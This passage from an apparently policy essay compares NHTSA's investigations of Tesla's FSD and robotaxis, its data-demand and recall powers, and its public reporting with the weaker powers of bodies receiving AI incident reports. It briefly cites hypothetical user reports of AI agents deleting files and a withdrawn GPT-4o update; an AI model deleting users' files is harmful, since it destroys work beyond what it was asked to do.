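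The poor-visibility investigation went further with far fewer incidents. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and none came from an owner's complaint. The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which usually precedes a recall and in this case covers about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD allegedly failed to detect that glare or fog had impaired its cameras, and failed to warn the driver. Drivers would find this harder to notice than a car running a red light, especially if nothing goes wrong, so mandatory reports can cover failures that the public does not recognise.

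Mandatory reports also have gaps. In the same week that it announced the traffic-violation investigation, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about late crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that the agency had found "numerous" reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla filed them. A regulator that regularly receives owners' complaints can learn of a crash without waiting for the company, and can ask why the company hasn't reported it.

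The school-zone case began with a petition to investigate a defect, which is stronger than an ordinary complaint. Anyone can file one, and NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petition arrived on September 23, 2026, with links to three videos of Tesla's robotaxis. Nobody had crashed or been hurt. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at around January 21, 2027. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation.

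The petition came from a member of the public with three videos, and in response NHTSA estimated that it concerned about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla does not disclose the size of the fleet, and Lambert had not seen a federal figure for it before. He suspects that the estimate includes cars that are registered but not in service, but it can still serve as a rough denominator for incident rates.

### Which powers matter

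Unlike most recipients of AI reports, NHTSA can demand a company's data, investigate for as long as it needs, and order a recall.

| Recipient | Can it demand the company's records? | Can it order a correction? | What must it do for the person who reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | It already has them | It can make one itself | Nothing, unless it has promised to |
| CERT/CC | No | No | Nothing by law |
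| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not under SB 53's reporting provisions | No | Nothing; it need not review the report |
| FTC | Yes | Yes, through a settlement or legal proceedings | Nothing for an individual complaint |
| EU market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes, if someone has broken the Act | Take the complaint into account |
| NHTSA | Yes, with daily fines for failing to answer | Yes, by ordering a recall | Decide on a petition within 120 days; nothing for an ordinary complaint |

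The power to demand data compensates most for the weaknesses of public reports. A complaint about FSD usually doesn't establish why the car moved, and nobody can calculate how often this happens from 62 complaints alone. Tesla's logs and mileage figures can help with both. An AI agency with the same power could take a few dozen reports of deleted files, ask the developer for the sessions, model versions and total number of sessions, and calculate a rate. California's office could do little with those reports except read them or forward them.

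The power to order a recall matters even when nobody uses it, because a company that knows an investigation may end in a recall has a reason to fix the problem first. It is impossible to say how much this influenced Tesla's updates, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without the threat of a recall. Legal powers probably matter most when a correction is expensive, when the company disputes the problem, or when too few people have noticed it to cause embarrassment.

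A recall does not guarantee that a problem stays fixed. In February 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with an earlier version of FSD, partly because they might drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, and corrected them with a software update. In the December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked about cars doing the same thing. An agency that ordered a developer to correct a language model would face the same difficulty, because later training could bring the behaviour back. It would need to keep accepting reports after the correction and compare them by model version.

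The comparison with cars also has limits. US law lets NHTSA act against a vehicle defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, and each car's identification number links it to a software version. No equivalent general law covers chatbots, and a user may not know which model answered. Giving an AI agency the power to demand data would let it identify the model, but lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that gives a wrong answer once in 50 attempts.

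### Secrecy after a report

NHTSA conducts much of its work in public. Anyone can look up the complaints it cites, download the company crash reports, and read its questions to Tesla and the extensions it granted. Companies' answers are harder to see because companies can ask the agency to keep business information confidential, normally with a redacted version for the public. In the poor-visibility investigation, Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists. Parts of the crash reports are also redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the federal records but questioned how much the public could learn from redacted entries.

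An agency can reasonably keep private information and unfixed security flaws secret, and a company may hand over logs more readily if its competitors can't read them. None of this justifies hiding whether a report arrived, whether anyone reviewed it, and what the agency decided. NHTSA publishes this kind of information even when Tesla's answers are confidential, while California and New York promise only yearly summaries.

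Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when an agency fails to act. Journalists could tell whether NHTSA had missed its 120-day deadline on the school-zone petition by checking the date on the file. But if California's office left a hundred public reports unread, each sender would know only about their own report.

### When nobody answers

People who never hear what happened to a report have less reason to send another. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in Australian hospitals, and more than half of each group named lack of feedback as a barrier. They had a duty to their patients and a reporting system at work. A chatbot user with no such duty would probably give up sooner, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

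People tend to keep using reporting systems that respond to them. NASA sends pilots a stamped receipt for their reports, companies answer nearly all the complaints that the CFPB forwards to them, and both systems receive large numbers of reports. Neither case isolates the effect of the response, because pilots also want immunity and many of the CFPB's complainants want a better credit score.

An agency cannot investigate every report, and writing a personal explanation for each would take staff away from the serious ones. It can still give each report a number and publish how it handled each one. NHTSA attached the reference numbers of all 62 complaints to its December letter to Tesla, so owners who had kept their number could see that the agency had raised their complaint with the company.
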